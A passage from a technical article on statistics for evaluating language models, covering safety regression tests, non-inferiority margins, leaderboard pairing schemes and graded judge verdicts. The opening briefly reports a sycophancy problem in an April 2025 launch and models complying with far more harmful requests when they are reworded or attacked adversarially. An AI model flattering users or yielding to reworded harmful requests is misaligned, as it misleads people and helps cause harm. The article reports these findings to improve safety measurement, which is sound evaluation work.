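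Separate scores also cannot reveal a problem that no category covers, as happened with sycophancy in OpenAI's launch process in April 2025. Even a well-covered category may include only straightforward requests. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that every model it tested became much less safe under adversarial prompts, despite strong results on standard benchmarks. Latif and colleagues found the same with reworded requests. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, complied with 13.1% of harmful requests in their original wording and 91.5% in the most effective of the styles tested. The 91.5% figure is a worst case and does not describe ordinary use, but a new version of a model could become easier to manipulate while its compliance rate on the original wording stayed the same.

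### Counting severe failures

Some failures matter however good the rest of a model's answers are. An evaluator can set an absolute limit on them, such as no more than one dangerous medical instruction per 1,000 relevant prompts, and apply it to every version. Whether a version meets the limit then doesn't depend on the strength of its opponent or the number of harmless prompts in the rest of the test.

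Absolute scores can also saturate. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google tested models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly, so they looked almost identical. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants, those five scored 80.5% to 92.4%, averaging 85.8%.

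Repeating a question exposes differences that a single score hides, because small error rates add up. A model that is right 98% of the time, with independent errors, gives four right answers in a row 92% of the time. At 96%, the figure is 85%. The exam is only a parallel, since it tests elementary skills rather than safety. It also uses starting questions that at least one model on a test panel had already got wrong, so the error rates don't apply to easy questions in general. But the same reasoning applies to a safety test that includes each dangerous question only once. If attempts were independent, a model that refuses 98% of the time would have a 64% chance of complying at least once in 50 attempts.

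Absolute limits are hard to verify mainly because severe failures are rare. By the rule of three, showing that a model meets a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 relevant prompts without a failure. A judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of safe answers would produce about 15 false alarms on those prompts, so people have to check the answers it flags. They would also need to check some of the answers it passes, because a judge that misses half the failures makes the failure rate look half as high as it is.

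Safety evaluations also need a rule for scoring missing answers. In the audit by Latif and colleagues, VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, finished its reasoning with a recorded answer on only 63.8% of AILuminate prompts, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower its unsafe rate to 11.7%, although failing to finish is not the same as refusing. Under that rule, a new version would seem safer if it simply ran out of space more often.

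Results can also change when an evaluator repeats a test. Latif and colleagues twice compared the original VibeThinker with a version retrained for safety, using the same recorded settings both times. In one run, the retrained version's unsafe rate was 3.0 points higher than the original's, and in the other it was 5.5 points lower. For their main results, they averaged over eight answers to each prompt, a sensible precaution before claiming that a model has become safer or less safe.

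### Testing that a new version is not much worse

A safety test with too few prompts will rarely detect a statistically significant difference between two versions of a model, even when the versions do differ. Developers often mistakenly treat two versions as equally safe because the difference between their scores isn't significant.

Latif and colleagues, for example, tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off and on, and its unsafe rate was 1.7 points higher with reasoning on. The increase narrowly missed significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.0535). But that p-value implies a standard error of about 0.9 points and a 95% interval from roughly no change to 3.5 points worse, so the result is much better evidence of an increase than of no change.

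A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new version. Medical researchers use such tests to check that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. The evaluator decides in advance how large an increase in the unsafe rate would be tolerable, and calls this the margin, δ. The new version passes only if

(new unsafe rate − old unsafe rate) + 1.645 × standard error < δ

The left side is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the increase. For Qwen3-8B it is about 3.2 points, so reasoning mode would fail with a margin of one or two points and pass with a margin of four. A small test has a large standard error, so testing on too little data now makes a version harder to approve.

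If both versions have the same true unsafe rate r, an 80% chance of passing requires approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2r(1 − r) / δ²

prompts for each version.

| Unsafe rate of both versions | Margin | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points | 1,470 |
| 5% | 1 point | 5,870 |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 23,500 |
| 1% | 1 point | 1,220 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 4,890 |

Using the same prompts for both versions usually reduces these numbers, as it does for win rates, but halving the margin still quadruples the number of prompts needed, so developers have a reason to choose a large one. They cannot choose the margin from statistics alone. Each category needs its own, because an extra unsafe answer per 100 prompts may be tolerable for mild rudeness but not for instructions that could get someone killed. Developers also need to fix the margin before anyone sees the results, since a developer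 who already knows that the upper limit is 3.2 points can always decide that 3.5 is acceptable.

The margin should also be small compared with the old rate. If the old version gave unsafe answers to 1% of prompts, a margin of one percentage point would allow that rate to double. Because each new version may be slightly worse than the last and still pass, ten releases with this margin could raise the unsafe rate by nearly ten points. Also testing each version against a fixed older release prevents this.

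Evaluators can apply the same test to win rates, but a fixed margin is misleading when they are saturated. A rule that lets the win rate fall by three percentage points allows a decline of about 21 Elo points if the win rate starts at 50%, but about 175 if it starts at 98.2%.

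## Choosing better-matched opponents

When a model wins nearly 100% of its comparisons, the evaluator can get more information by choosing an opponent that beats it more often. The evaluator can replace a fixed baseline, or choose a new opponent for each model or even each vote. Results against different opponents must then be put on one scale, and most of the drawbacks come from that step.

### Replacing the baseline

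To replace a baseline, the evaluator tries several candidates on a small set of prompts. A good candidate loses to the leading models between 25% and 75% of the time, since each comparison then gives at least three-quarters as much information as an evenly matched one. The judge then compares every model with the new baseline. If the evaluator has kept the older models' answers, this takes only judging time, even for models that are no longer available.

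Without a full rerun, old and new scores are comparable only if some models face both baselines. For each of these linking models, its lead over the old baseline minus its lead over the new one gives an estimate of the gap between the baselines. These estimates can differ a lot, as they did when AlpacaEval changed baselines. GPT-4's win rates of 95.3% and 22.1% put it 523 Elo points ahead of the first baseline and 219 behind the second, so the baselines would be 742 points apart. Vicuna-13B's win rates of 70.4% and 5.8% imply a gap of only 634 points. The two estimates differ by about two and a half standard errors. AlpacaEval changed its judge at the same time, which may explain much of the discrepancy, but an evaluator with only one linking model could not have detected it.

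Errors also accumulate with each change of baseline. If the errors are independent, their variances add. When each new baseline beats the previous one on 75% of 500 prompts, the standard error grows from 18 points after one change to 25 after two and 36 after four. Using 5,000 prompts instead would reduce the standard error after four changes to 11 points.

More prompts don't reduce the error caused by non-transitive preferences. Preferences were non-transitive in the chain from GPT-4 Turbo through GPT-4o to Claude 3 Opus, which was off by about 33 points. If each of four links were off by 15 points in the same direction, the final rating would be off by 60, regardless of the number of prompts. Comparing the first and last baselines directly wouldn't detect this drift reliably, because the newer one would win about 99% of the time, and the standard error with 500 prompts would be 71 points.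 Using several linking models at each change is a better safeguard, because their estimates will differ if the preferences are badly non-transitive.

### Placing a new model by binary search

A leaderboard with many models can choose an opponent for each newcomer. At first, the evaluator doesn't know which opponents would be close. Inclusion Arena solves this with placement matches, which Wang and colleagues describe as a binary search:

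1. The newcomer faces the model in the middle of the ranking for a fixed number of comparisons.
2. If it wins more than half, the search continues in the upper half of the ranking, and otherwise in the lower half.
3. The newcomer then faces the middle model of that half, and so on.
4. The search stops when the win rate is close to 50% or fewer than three models remain. The last opponent's rating and the win rate against it give the newcomer's first rating.

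With 100 models, the search takes at most six or seven rounds. At ten comparisons per round, the number Wang and colleagues used in one simulation, a newcomer needs no more than about 70 comparisons. But rounds this short often send the search in the wrong direction. A newcomer that is 50 Elo points stronger than its opponent will lose most of its ten comparisons 22% of the time, and one that is 100 points stronger will do so 11% of the time. These errors matter less on Inclusion Arena, where later votes correct the first rating.

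Binary search is riskier as a way to set a model's final rank. Son, Oh and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Arena-Lite* by inserting models into a ranking of leading models, with 500 prompts divided among the rounds. With GPT-4o as the judge, binary search placed models an average of 1.72 places from their correct rank. Comparing each new model with the top model on all 500 prompts gave an average error of 1.39 places. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the errors were 1.50 and 1.37.

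Binary search's large advantage for the six strongest models seems to be a mistake in the paper's table. The summary gives an average error of 0.92 places with binary search and 1.98 without it, but the model-by-model results average about 1.2 and 1.0. All the models came from the top of Arena's leaderboard, so the best one was probably a reasonable match for the others. It would be a much worse opponent for a weak newcomer.

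### Proximity sampling

Once a newcomer has a rating, Inclusion Arena usually compares it only with models whose ratings are within a set threshold of its own. The platform first picks a model, favouring those that have rarely faced one of the models within their threshold. It then picks an opponent within the threshold, favouring those the first model has faced least. This keeps a few popular pairs from getting most of the votes.

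Wang and colleagues simulated 100 models with ratings spread over 1,000 points, and varied both the threshold and the total number of comparisons. They also allowed some random pairings outside the threshold, as happens on a real platform. The estimated ratings were closest to the true ones when the threshold was around 150 points, within which the stronger model wins at most 70% of the time.

In a related calculation with 10,000 comparisons, proximity sampling reduced the total variance of the ratings by 37% compared with random pairing. With a million comparisons, the reduction was 32%. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, so random pairing would need about 1.6 times as many to match the 37% reduction. The error bars shrink less, by about 21%.

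Closer matching has a limited advantage over random pairing. If the models' ratings are spread evenly over 1,000 points, a random comparison provides on average 53% as much information as one between equally rated models, so closer matching can provide at most 1.9 times as much information per vote.

The gain was smaller with real votes. Wang and colleagues replayed 1.09 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models in chronological order, choosing which ones to use. Proximity sampling did worse than Arena's own pairings at narrow thresholds and matched or beat them only from about 250 points. In their example of its efficiency, it reached a typical rating error of 3.07 points with 66% of the votes, about 12% fewer than the 75% that Arena's pairings needed to reach 3.00. Arena's pairings weren't purely random, which made them harder to beat. The test was also limited because the method could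 choose only from pairs that Arena had already shown to voters.

### Why a narrow threshold fails

Comparing closely matched models is the best way to find out which of two adjacent models is stronger, but a poor way to measure the gap between the top and bottom of a leaderboard, because that estimate depends on a long chain of comparisons. The table shows how precisely an 800-point gap is estimated when an evaluator divides 1,000 comparisons equally among the links of a single chain.

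| Links in the chain | Gap at each link (Elo) | Win rate at each link | Standard error of the total gap (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 99% | 55 |
| 2 | 400 | 91% | 38 |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 51 |
| 8 | 100 | 64% | 92 |
| 16 | 50 | 57% | 178 |

A chain of sixteen nearly even matches gives a much worse estimate than one extremely lopsided match, because each link adds its own error and shorter links leave fewer comparisons for each. The most efficient link is about 417 points long, with a win rate of 92%. A leaderboard has many parallel chains and also needs to rank neighbours, and both favour shorter links. This is consistent with the best threshold of 150 points in the simulation, where the models were densely packed, and the higher best threshold for Arena's real data, where many pairs had few or no votes.

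In the worst case, a narrow threshold splits the leaderboard into groups of models that are never compared with each other. If the weakest of ten leading models is 160 points above the next model and the threshold is 150, no votes measure the gap between the two groups. Inclusion Arena's rule guarantees each model a minimum number of neighbours, even if some are outside the threshold, but this wouldn't reconnect a group that has enough models to meet the minimum on its own.

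### Swiss and knockout tournaments

A Swiss tournament, a format common in chess, pairs players with similar results so far without eliminating anyone. Xu and colleagues, who found non-transitive preferences in AI judges, designed a version for adding models to a leaderboard. The new model faces one opponent on every prompt, then the evaluator refits the Bradley-Terry model and uses the updated ratings to choose the next opponent. The number of opponents grows with the logarithm of the number of models, so a new model on a 20-model leaderboard faces five opponents instead of 19.

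The researchers used Arena's human ranking as their standard. On AlpacaEval's instructions, the rank correlation with Arena was 0.854 for an all-pairs tournament and 0.814 for AlpacaEval's fixed baseline. The Swiss version did almost as well as the all-pairs tournament. With AlpacaEval's length correction, the correlations rose to 0.964 and 0.950 and the gap narrowed, so correcting for length improved the rankings much more than changing the opponents did.

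*HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) used a Swiss schedule to rank nine models by the jokes they wrote. Comparing every pair takes 36 comparisons per prompt, and many of these are predictable. For example, in one of the paper's two full tournaments, GPT-5 was rated 791 points above Qwen 2.5 7B, which implies a 99% win rate. The table shows how closely the rankings from two AI judges agreed under each schedule, averaged over two sets of prompts.

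| Schedule | Comparisons per prompt | Kendall's τ between the judges |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 36 | 0.889 |
| Three Swiss rounds | 12 | 0.861 |
| Two Swiss rounds | 8 | 0.806 |

With nine models, one reversed pair lowers τ by 0.056, so the judges disagreed on two pairs under the full schedule and on an average of two and a half after three Swiss rounds. That is a small increase in disagreement for two-thirds fewer comparisons. But agreement between judges doesn't show that either ranking is right, and results for nine models may not apply to a leaderboard of hundreds.

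Arena-Lite uses knockout tournaments, as SEAL does, but draws a random bracket for each prompt. It then fits the Bradley-Terry model to the matches from all prompts. With 19 models, a knockout takes 18 comparisons per prompt, one fewer than comparing each model with a baseline requires. The strongest models play the most matches, often against each other.

Son and colleagues compared this design with Arena-Hard's original GPT-4 baseline for 19 leading models. With GPT-4o as the judge and 500 prompts, the knockout ranking had a median correlation of 0.970 with Arena's, compared with 0.964 for the baseline, a difference of about three swaps between neighbouring models. With 250 prompts, the knockout was slightly worse (0.960 against 0.963), although Son and colleagues describe it as better at every size of prompt set. Its advantage was larger with weaker judges such as GPT-4o mini (0.933 against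 0.912), but neither design worked well with the two smallest judges.

Knockouts also tend to understate large gaps between models. A weak model reaches the second round mainly on prompts where it wrote a good answer, so a strong model faces its better answers there. Suppose 20% of the weak model's answers are excellent and the rest are poor, and the strong model beats the excellent ones 50% of the time and the poor ones 95% of the time. The strong model's overall win rate should then be 86%. If excellent answers survive the first round 90% of the time and poor ones 30%, the strong model will win only 76% of their second-round matches. The Bradley-Terry fit treats every match as typical, so it would estimate the gap as about 200 points instead of 315.

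### Arena's sampling rule

Arena's original paper proposed choosing the pairs whose next vote would most reduce the uncertainty about their win rate. For a pair with an estimated win rate p and n votes so far, that reduction is

w = √(p(1 − p)/n) − √(p(1 − p)/(n + 1))

The platform picks pairs with probability proportional to w. An even pair with 100 votes has a weight of 0.00025, five times that of a lopsided pair with 100 votes and a 99% win rate. But w falls quickly as votes accumulate, and after 400 votes the even pair's weight is 0.00003, less than the lopsided pair's weight after 100. In the long run, the even pair gets about twice as many votes as the lopsided one, although each of its votes gives 25 times as much information about the rating gap. The rule therefore does more to even out the number of votes than to avoid lopsided pairs.

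Chiang and colleagues found that their rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates to a given precision, while random sampling needed 6,800. The rule therefore saved 35% of the votes. The 54% saving sometimes attributed to it is a misreading, since 54% is how many more votes random sampling needed. For the model scores that determine the ranking, the rule needed 16,400 votes and random sampling needed 17,200, a saving of just under 5%. The smaller saving makes sense because the rule targets uncertainty about win rates, which is small for lopsided pairs even when the rating gap is very uncertain.

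An outside test also found only a small benefit from Arena's rule. *UNICBE* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) ranked sets of 15 models on AlpacaEval's instructions and compared the results with the same judge's verdicts on all pairs. Arena's rule was slightly better than random sampling with GPT-4o as the judge and no better with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Comparing models against a fixed baseline was far worse than either method.

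Their own method also favours uncertain pairs, but it spreads the comparisons evenly over models, pairs and prompts. It needed about 17% fewer comparisons than random sampling to reach the same accuracy, and over 50% fewer when new models kept joining. When the researchers removed one part of the method at a time, accuracy fell most without the part that spreads comparisons over pairs and prompts. On a growing leaderboard, giving new models enough comparisons may matter more than finding each model's closest match.

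### How adaptive pairing distorts ratings

Using past results to choose the next comparison can bias the ratings. Suppose a new model is as good as its opponent, and the evaluator runs a second comparison only if the new model wins the first. The new model's record is a single loss half the time, two wins a quarter of the time, and a win and a loss a quarter of the time. Its recorded win rate averages 37.5%, even though its true win rate is 50%.

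Uneven sampling can also bias the ratings when one strength per model can't predict every match-up, as on arena leaderboards. Inverse-probability weighting addresses both problems. The platform records the probability of choosing each pair and divides the vote's weight by that probability. A vote on a pair that had a 20% chance counts 5 times, and one on a pair that had a 2% chance counts 50 times. On average, every pair then has the same influence on the ratings, however often the platform showed it.

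Sargent and colleagues tested the effect with ten models, real prompts and answers, and simulated human preferences. Each trial had 10,000 comparisons, and every policy picked a random pair at least 10% of the time. The table shows how often a 90% confidence interval for the rating gap contained the true value, for the pair out of 45 where this happened least often.

| How the platform mostly chose pairs | Ordinary fit | With inverse-probability weights |
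|---|---|---|
| Among the five models rated highest so far | 40% | 88% |
| Models with similar ratings | 50% | 87% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% |
| More often from the top 30%, based on Arena's 2025 policy | 72% | 88% |

Arena's 2024 rule needed no correction because it sampled the pairs almost evenly. A rule that favoured pairs with similar ratings, much like proximity sampling, made the ordinary intervals unreliable. The "true" gap in this test gives every pair equal weight, including lopsided ones. An evaluator who cares only about close rivals could reasonably want a different target, but should choose it deliberately rather than inherit it from the sampling rule. Inclusion Arena uses an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, but Wang and colleagues found that a single strength per model fits its votes better than it fits Arena's, which should reduce the bias.

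The weights make the estimates less precise. Suppose a model has 900 comparisons with one opponent and 100 with another, and wins about half of each. If the two opponents count equally, its average win rate has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 if it had faced each one 500 times.

The weights also require every pair to keep a real chance of selection. Sargent and colleagues considered a platform that combines human votes with an AI judge's predictions of those votes. If the judge predicted every vote perfectly, the platform could stop asking people. But they proved that if human preferences are at all unpredictable and the chance of choosing some pair falls towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can improve at the usual rate, where the error is proportional to one over the square root of the total number of votes. For example, if the chance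 of choosing a pair is 1/t at vote t, the pair will get about 14 of the first million votes. With a constant chance of 1%, it would get about 10,000. The estimate could still improve more slowly, so the proof doesn't rule out learning the win rate eventually.

A better judge reduces the random sampling needed. In a simulation with four models, a perfect judge let the platform cut its costs by 53% without losing precision, mostly by showing the expensive models less often. A judge halfway between perfect and uninformative saved 14%, and an uninformative one saved almost nothing.

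Adaptive sampling can still be worth these complications when the evaluator has a specific question. To identify the best of ten models, Sargent and colleagues concentrated on pairs that included a possible winner. With 10,000 comparisons, they reached a statistically certain and correct answer in 52% of trials, compared with 38% for random pairing. Adding the AI judge's predictions raised the figure to 74%.

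### How chess programmers test their engines

Chess programmers faced the same problem long before language models. Modern engines beat any human and almost any old engine, so programmers learn little about a small code change from those games. Developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, therefore test each proposed change against a recent version of the program.

Two nearly identical engines draw most games that start from a balanced position. The developers therefore start games from openings that give one side an advantage, and each engine plays both sides of every opening. If one engine wins with the better position and draws with the worse one, it wins the pair.

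The number of games depends on the results. After each batch, a sequential test calculates a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the results fit one hypothesis, such as a small improvement, than another, such as no improvement. With 5% error rates, the test stops when the natural logarithm of this ratio reaches about 2.94 in either direction. An evaluator of language models could use the same rule to decide whether a new version wins 55% or 50% of comparisons with the previous one. This would take about 530 comparisons on average if either hypothesis were true, roughly half as many as a fixed-size test with the same error rates. Unlike an ordinary p-value, the sequential test accounts for repeated checks of the results.

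### Opponents for safety prompts

An opponent that matches a model in overall quality may be a poor match on safety prompts. Suppose two models each win half of their 1,000 comparisons with each other, but the first wins 98% of the 50 that concern safety. A one-logit decline in its safety would add only one or two losses. Proximity sampling would keep pairing the two models because their overall ratings would still be close.

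The evaluator can avoid this by choosing opponents from separate safety ratings, if there are enough safety comparisons to support them. A small panel of opponents with different safety records is simpler, since at least one is likely to be a reasonable match.

Sometimes no choice of opponent will help. If both models refuse every dangerous request, all the comparisons may be ties. Each model then has a win rate of exactly 50%, so they look perfectly matched, but the evaluator can't tell which is safer. The evaluator needs harder prompts, much as chess programmers use unbalanced openings to reduce draws. These prompts might be harmful requests with a plausible professional excuse, or conversations that become dangerous only after several turns.

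## Recording the size of a win

An evaluator who can't find a stronger baseline can keep the old one and ask the judge how much better the winning answer is. Graded verdicts usually have five levels: much worse, slightly worse, tie, slightly better and much better. Two models that beat a baseline 97% of the time may still differ in how often their answers are judged much better.

### Two models of ties

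The simplest graded scale has three levels: win, tie and loss. The Bradley-Terry model assigns no probability to ties, so evaluators usually count each one as half a win. Two older extensions give ties their own probability. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses both to rank models from repeated right and wrong answers. Both extensions replace each strength s with the positive number π = e^s.

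In the Rao-Kupper model, from 1967,

P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + κπ_B)

P(B wins) = π_B / (κπ_A + π_B)

and the remaining probability belongs to ties. With κ = 1 there are no ties, and a larger κ makes them more common. As *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains, Rao and Kupper reasoned that some judges cannot perceive small differences. A model must therefore be ahead by ln κ logits before it has an even chance of a win.

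In the Davidson model, from 1970,

P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_Aπ_B))

P(tie) = ν√(π_Aπ_B) / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_Aπ_B))

Here ν controls how common ties are. Davidson wanted the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to equal π_A/π_B, as Luce's choice axiom requires. The Rao-Kupper model violates this axiom.

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), which applies both the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, notes that ties become more likely as two chatbots get closer in strength. The two models predict different tie rates for mismatched pairs, though. Suppose equally strong chatbots tie 25% of the time, so κ is 5/3 in Rao-Kupper and ν is 2/3 in Davidson. For a chatbot that wins 20 times for every loss, Rao-Kupper predicts ties in 7% of comparisons and Davidson in 12%. An evaluator with enough votes on badly matched pairs can check which prediction is closer to the observed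 rate.

For models that are fairly close, the way ties are handled may hardly matter. Cattelan analyzes the preferences of 303 Vienna students among six universities for a semester abroad. The students expressed no preference in about 11% of comparisons. Modeling these ties explicitly, instead of counting each as half a win for both universities, reduced the standard errors by about 5% and left the universities in the same order.

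### A model with five levels

The ordered logistic model extends the Rao-Kupper idea to more levels. It assumes that the judge perceives a margin equal to the rating gap g plus random noise, and chooses a level by comparing that margin with fixed cutpoints. If c_h is the upper cutpoint of level h,

P(level h or lower) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c_h − g)))

Five levels need four cutpoints, say −3, −1, 1 and 3 logits. A perceived margin above 3 then gives "much better", one between 1 and 3 gives "slightly better", and one between −1 and 1 gives a tie. If a model's true margin is 3 logits, it gets "much better" 50% of the time, "slightly better" 38%, a tie 10%, and one of the two losing levels about 2%.

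To find the information in one verdict, the evaluator takes the rate at which each level's probability P_k changes with the gap, squares it, divides by P_k, and adds up the results:

I = Σ (dP_k/dg)² / P_k

*Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) uses this formula to derive error bars for both tie models and for a four-level ordered model. With two levels, the formula reduces to p(1 − p). The win rates in the table assume the judge must pick a winner.

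| Gap in logits | Gap in Elo points | Win rate | Share of "much better" verdicts | Information, five levels | Information, win or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 5% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 521 | 95.3% | 50% | 0.27 | 0.045 |
| 4.5 | 782 | 98.9% | 82% | 0.15 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 1,042 | 99.8% | 95% | 0.045 | 0.0025 |

Grading the size of a win adds little information when the two models are equal. When one model is 3 logits ahead, each graded verdict carries six times as much information as a plain win or loss, because verdicts still vary between "slightly better" and "much better". If one model is 3 logits ahead of a baseline and a second is 50 Elo points stronger than the first, telling them apart takes about 4,800 comparisons per model with win/loss verdicts and about 710 with five levels.

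The one-logit safety regression that lowered a win rate from 98.2% to 95.3% would also be easier to see on this scale, because the share of "much better" verdicts would fall from 73% to 50%.

At 6 logits, nearly every verdict is "much better", and five-level verdicts carry only as much information as win/loss verdicts do at 3 logits. Grading therefore delays saturation by 3 logits but does not prevent it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a judge who can use seven levels might help. Adding cutpoints at −5 and 5 would raise the information at 6 logits from 0.045 to about 0.20, but the new top level would eventually saturate too.

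A continuous measure of the margin, as in the Gaussian model, would have no ceiling. But no judge of essays or advice provides one, and a score from 1 to 10 also has a ceiling.

The ordered model also assumes that the judge uses the same cutpoints for every prompt and model. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to rank models from any number of preference levels without relying on the Bradley-Terry model.

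### How benchmarks turn levels into scores

Benchmarks usually give each level a fixed number instead of estimating cutpoints. Arena-Hard counts a "much better" verdict as three wins, a "slightly better" verdict as one, and a tie as half a win for each side (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*). WildBench gives 1 point for "much better", 0.5 for "slightly better", 0 for a tie, and −0.5 or −1 for the corresponding losses. The table shows the average of these points multiplied by 100.

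The two rules can rank the same models differently. Suppose three models each face a baseline on 100 prompts.

| Verdicts | Plain win rate | Arena-Hard's weights | WildBench's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 slightly better | 100% | 100% | +50 |
| 100 much better | 100% | 100% | +100 |
| 50 much better, 30 slightly better, 10 ties, 10 slightly worse | 85% | 92.5% | +60 |

Under Arena-Hard's rule, a model that narrowly wins every comparison gets the same score as one that clearly wins them all. A clear win counts as extra wins, but these are added to both the model's total and the overall total, so they don't change the score of a model that wins every comparison. WildBench's rule gives the two models different scores, but it also ranks the third model above the first, even though the third sometimes loses.

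These differences also affect precision. The next table shows how much information each rule extracts from the same judge, using the cutpoints from the earlier example.

| Scoring rule | Equal models | Gap of 3 logits |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss only | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| Win, tie or loss, with a tie as half a win | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Arena-Hard's weights | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| WildBench's scores | 0.28 | 0.25 |
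| Ordered logistic fit | 0.29 | 0.27 |

At 3 logits, Arena-Hard's weights do barely better than ignoring the size of each win, because near the ceiling its score depends mainly on the few ties and losses. WildBench's evenly spaced scores keep more than 90% of the available information. An evaluator who already has graded verdicts could therefore learn much more from them by changing only the scoring rule, provided the judge uses the levels consistently.

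### How many prompts grading saves

Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated the saving with real verdicts. Their sign test uses only which model did better on each prompt, while the Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of the difference. On a scale from −2 to 2, a model that clearly beats the baseline (2) and one that narrowly loses to it (−1) differ by 3, which counts for more in the Wilcoxon test than a difference of 1.

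They considered a stronger model that does better on about 55% of informative prompts, with an average baseline. The sign test needed 1,143 prompts, while the Wilcoxon test needed 930, or 19% fewer. They found the Wilcoxon figure by drawing samples from the verdicts on real pairs of models and increasing the number of prompts until the test succeeded 80% of the time.

Part of this saving may come from a mismatch between the two calculations. The sign-test figure is for an advantage of exactly five percentage points, while the simulation's code selects pairs with an advantage between five and six points. At 5.5 points, the sign test would need about 940 prompts, almost the same number as the Wilcoxon test.

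Both tests also use graded verdicts, which already make more prompts informative than win/loss verdicts would, so the comparison leaves out much of what grading contributes. It measures only the benefit of giving larger differences more weight once the judge has graded on five levels, and that benefit appears small.

### Why five levels can rank models worse

Gao and colleagues compared five-level verdicts with plain win/loss verdicts. Twelve AI judges ranked 18 models on the prompts of AlpacaEval and the original Arena-Hard, and the researchers measured how well each ranking matched Chatbot Arena's. They weighted the five-level verdicts as Arena-Hard does. The table gives the rank correlations for five of the judges when they compared every pair of models.

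| Judge | AlpacaEval, win/loss | AlpacaEval, five levels | Arena-Hard, win/loss | Arena-Hard, five levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.911 | 0.818 | 0.938 | 0.946 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.662 | 0.944 | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.901 | 0.503 | 0.934 | 0.841 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.459 | 0.422 | 0.841 | 0.924 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.682 | 0.480 | 0.810 | 0.649 |

Across twelve judges and both sets of prompts, five levels did worse in 20 of 24 cases. Two of the four exceptions are too small to matter, and a third involves a judge whose rankings were nearly unrelated to Arena's. The clearest exception is Qwen2.5 72B on Arena-Hard's prompts. GPT-4 Turbo's gain on those prompts is equivalent to only about four swaps between neighbouring models.

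The researchers suggest that weaker judges have trouble following the more complex instructions. When a judge gave no readable verdict, the researchers substituted a random one, which could make the problem worse. A random five-level verdict is a clear win or loss two times in five, and Arena-Hard's weights count each clear win or loss three times.

Following instructions is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's correlation on AlpacaEval's prompts also fell from 0.884 to 0.662. Another likely cause is that judges use the levels inconsistently. Suppose two models differ only in style, and each beats a baseline on 90% of prompts and narrowly loses the rest. The judge calls 60% of the first model's wins clear because its answers are long and confident, but only 30% of the second's. WildBench's rule would give the first model +67 and the second +53.5.

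People also differ in how they use a scale. Cattelan describes how researchers working on taste tests and cigarette brands noted that some people may use only some of the levels. Estimating separate cutpoints for different groups can correct for this. An evaluator could likewise estimate separate cutpoints for each AI judge, but this wouldn't help if one judge applied different standards to different models.

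Weighting verdicts by the size of the win can also make rankings much more sensitive to how the verdicts are combined. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, with Arena-Hard's prompts and a single GPT-4 baseline. They got a correlation of 0.889 when they fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the weighted verdicts, but only 0.792 when they used a win ratio. With plain win/loss verdicts, the two methods gave 0.928 and 0.926.

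Using Chatbot Arena's ranking as the reference also puts grading at a disadvantage, because that ranking depends on how often people prefer a model, not how strongly. Suppose a model narrowly wins 60 comparisons and clearly loses 40. Its win rate is 60%, but only 33% under Arena-Hard's weights. Which figure is better depends on whether the evaluator cares more about frequent small advantages or occasional large failures, but a comparison with Arena's ranking favours the 60% figure.

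### When the size of a win is only noise

Grading wins may add no information even when the judge uses the levels consistently. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, study a model in which the gap between two competitors determines who wins but not by how much. Once the winner is known, a clear win is equally likely whether the competitors are nearly equal or far apart. The level is then pure noise, and averaging the levels makes the ranking worse.

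Averaging graded scores can take many more comparisons than the plain win rate near the ceiling. Suppose 30% of each side's wins are clear, and a clear win counts three times as much as a slight one. Between equal models, the average graded score needs about 1.3 times as many comparisons as the plain win rate for the same precision. When one side wins 95% of the time, it needs 2.7 times as many. In the ordered logistic example, by contrast, a five-level fit at almost the same win rate needed about one-sixth as many.

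Xu and colleagues proved that in their model, with enough comparisons, the plain win count is more likely to give the right order. In simulations with 40 competitors and four grades of victory, the win count made fewer ranking errors in every setting they tried. Their result concerns simple averages. An evaluator who fitted their model by maximum likelihood would use only the wins, because in that model the grades contain no information about the gap.

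There is evidence that, with AI judges, clear wins become more common as the gap between two models grows. Kargi and Salinas had eight AI judges score both answers in each comparison on a ten-point scale. The median difference between the scores was about 0.61 points when both models came from the strongest quarter of the group, and about 1.54 points when one came from the strongest quarter and the other from the weakest.

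So the assumption behind *When Less Is More* seems too pessimistic for those judges, although scores from 1 to 10 differ from verbal levels such as "much better". An evaluator can test a judge's levels the same way, by checking whether clear wins are more common against weaker opponents.

### Judge probabilities as scores

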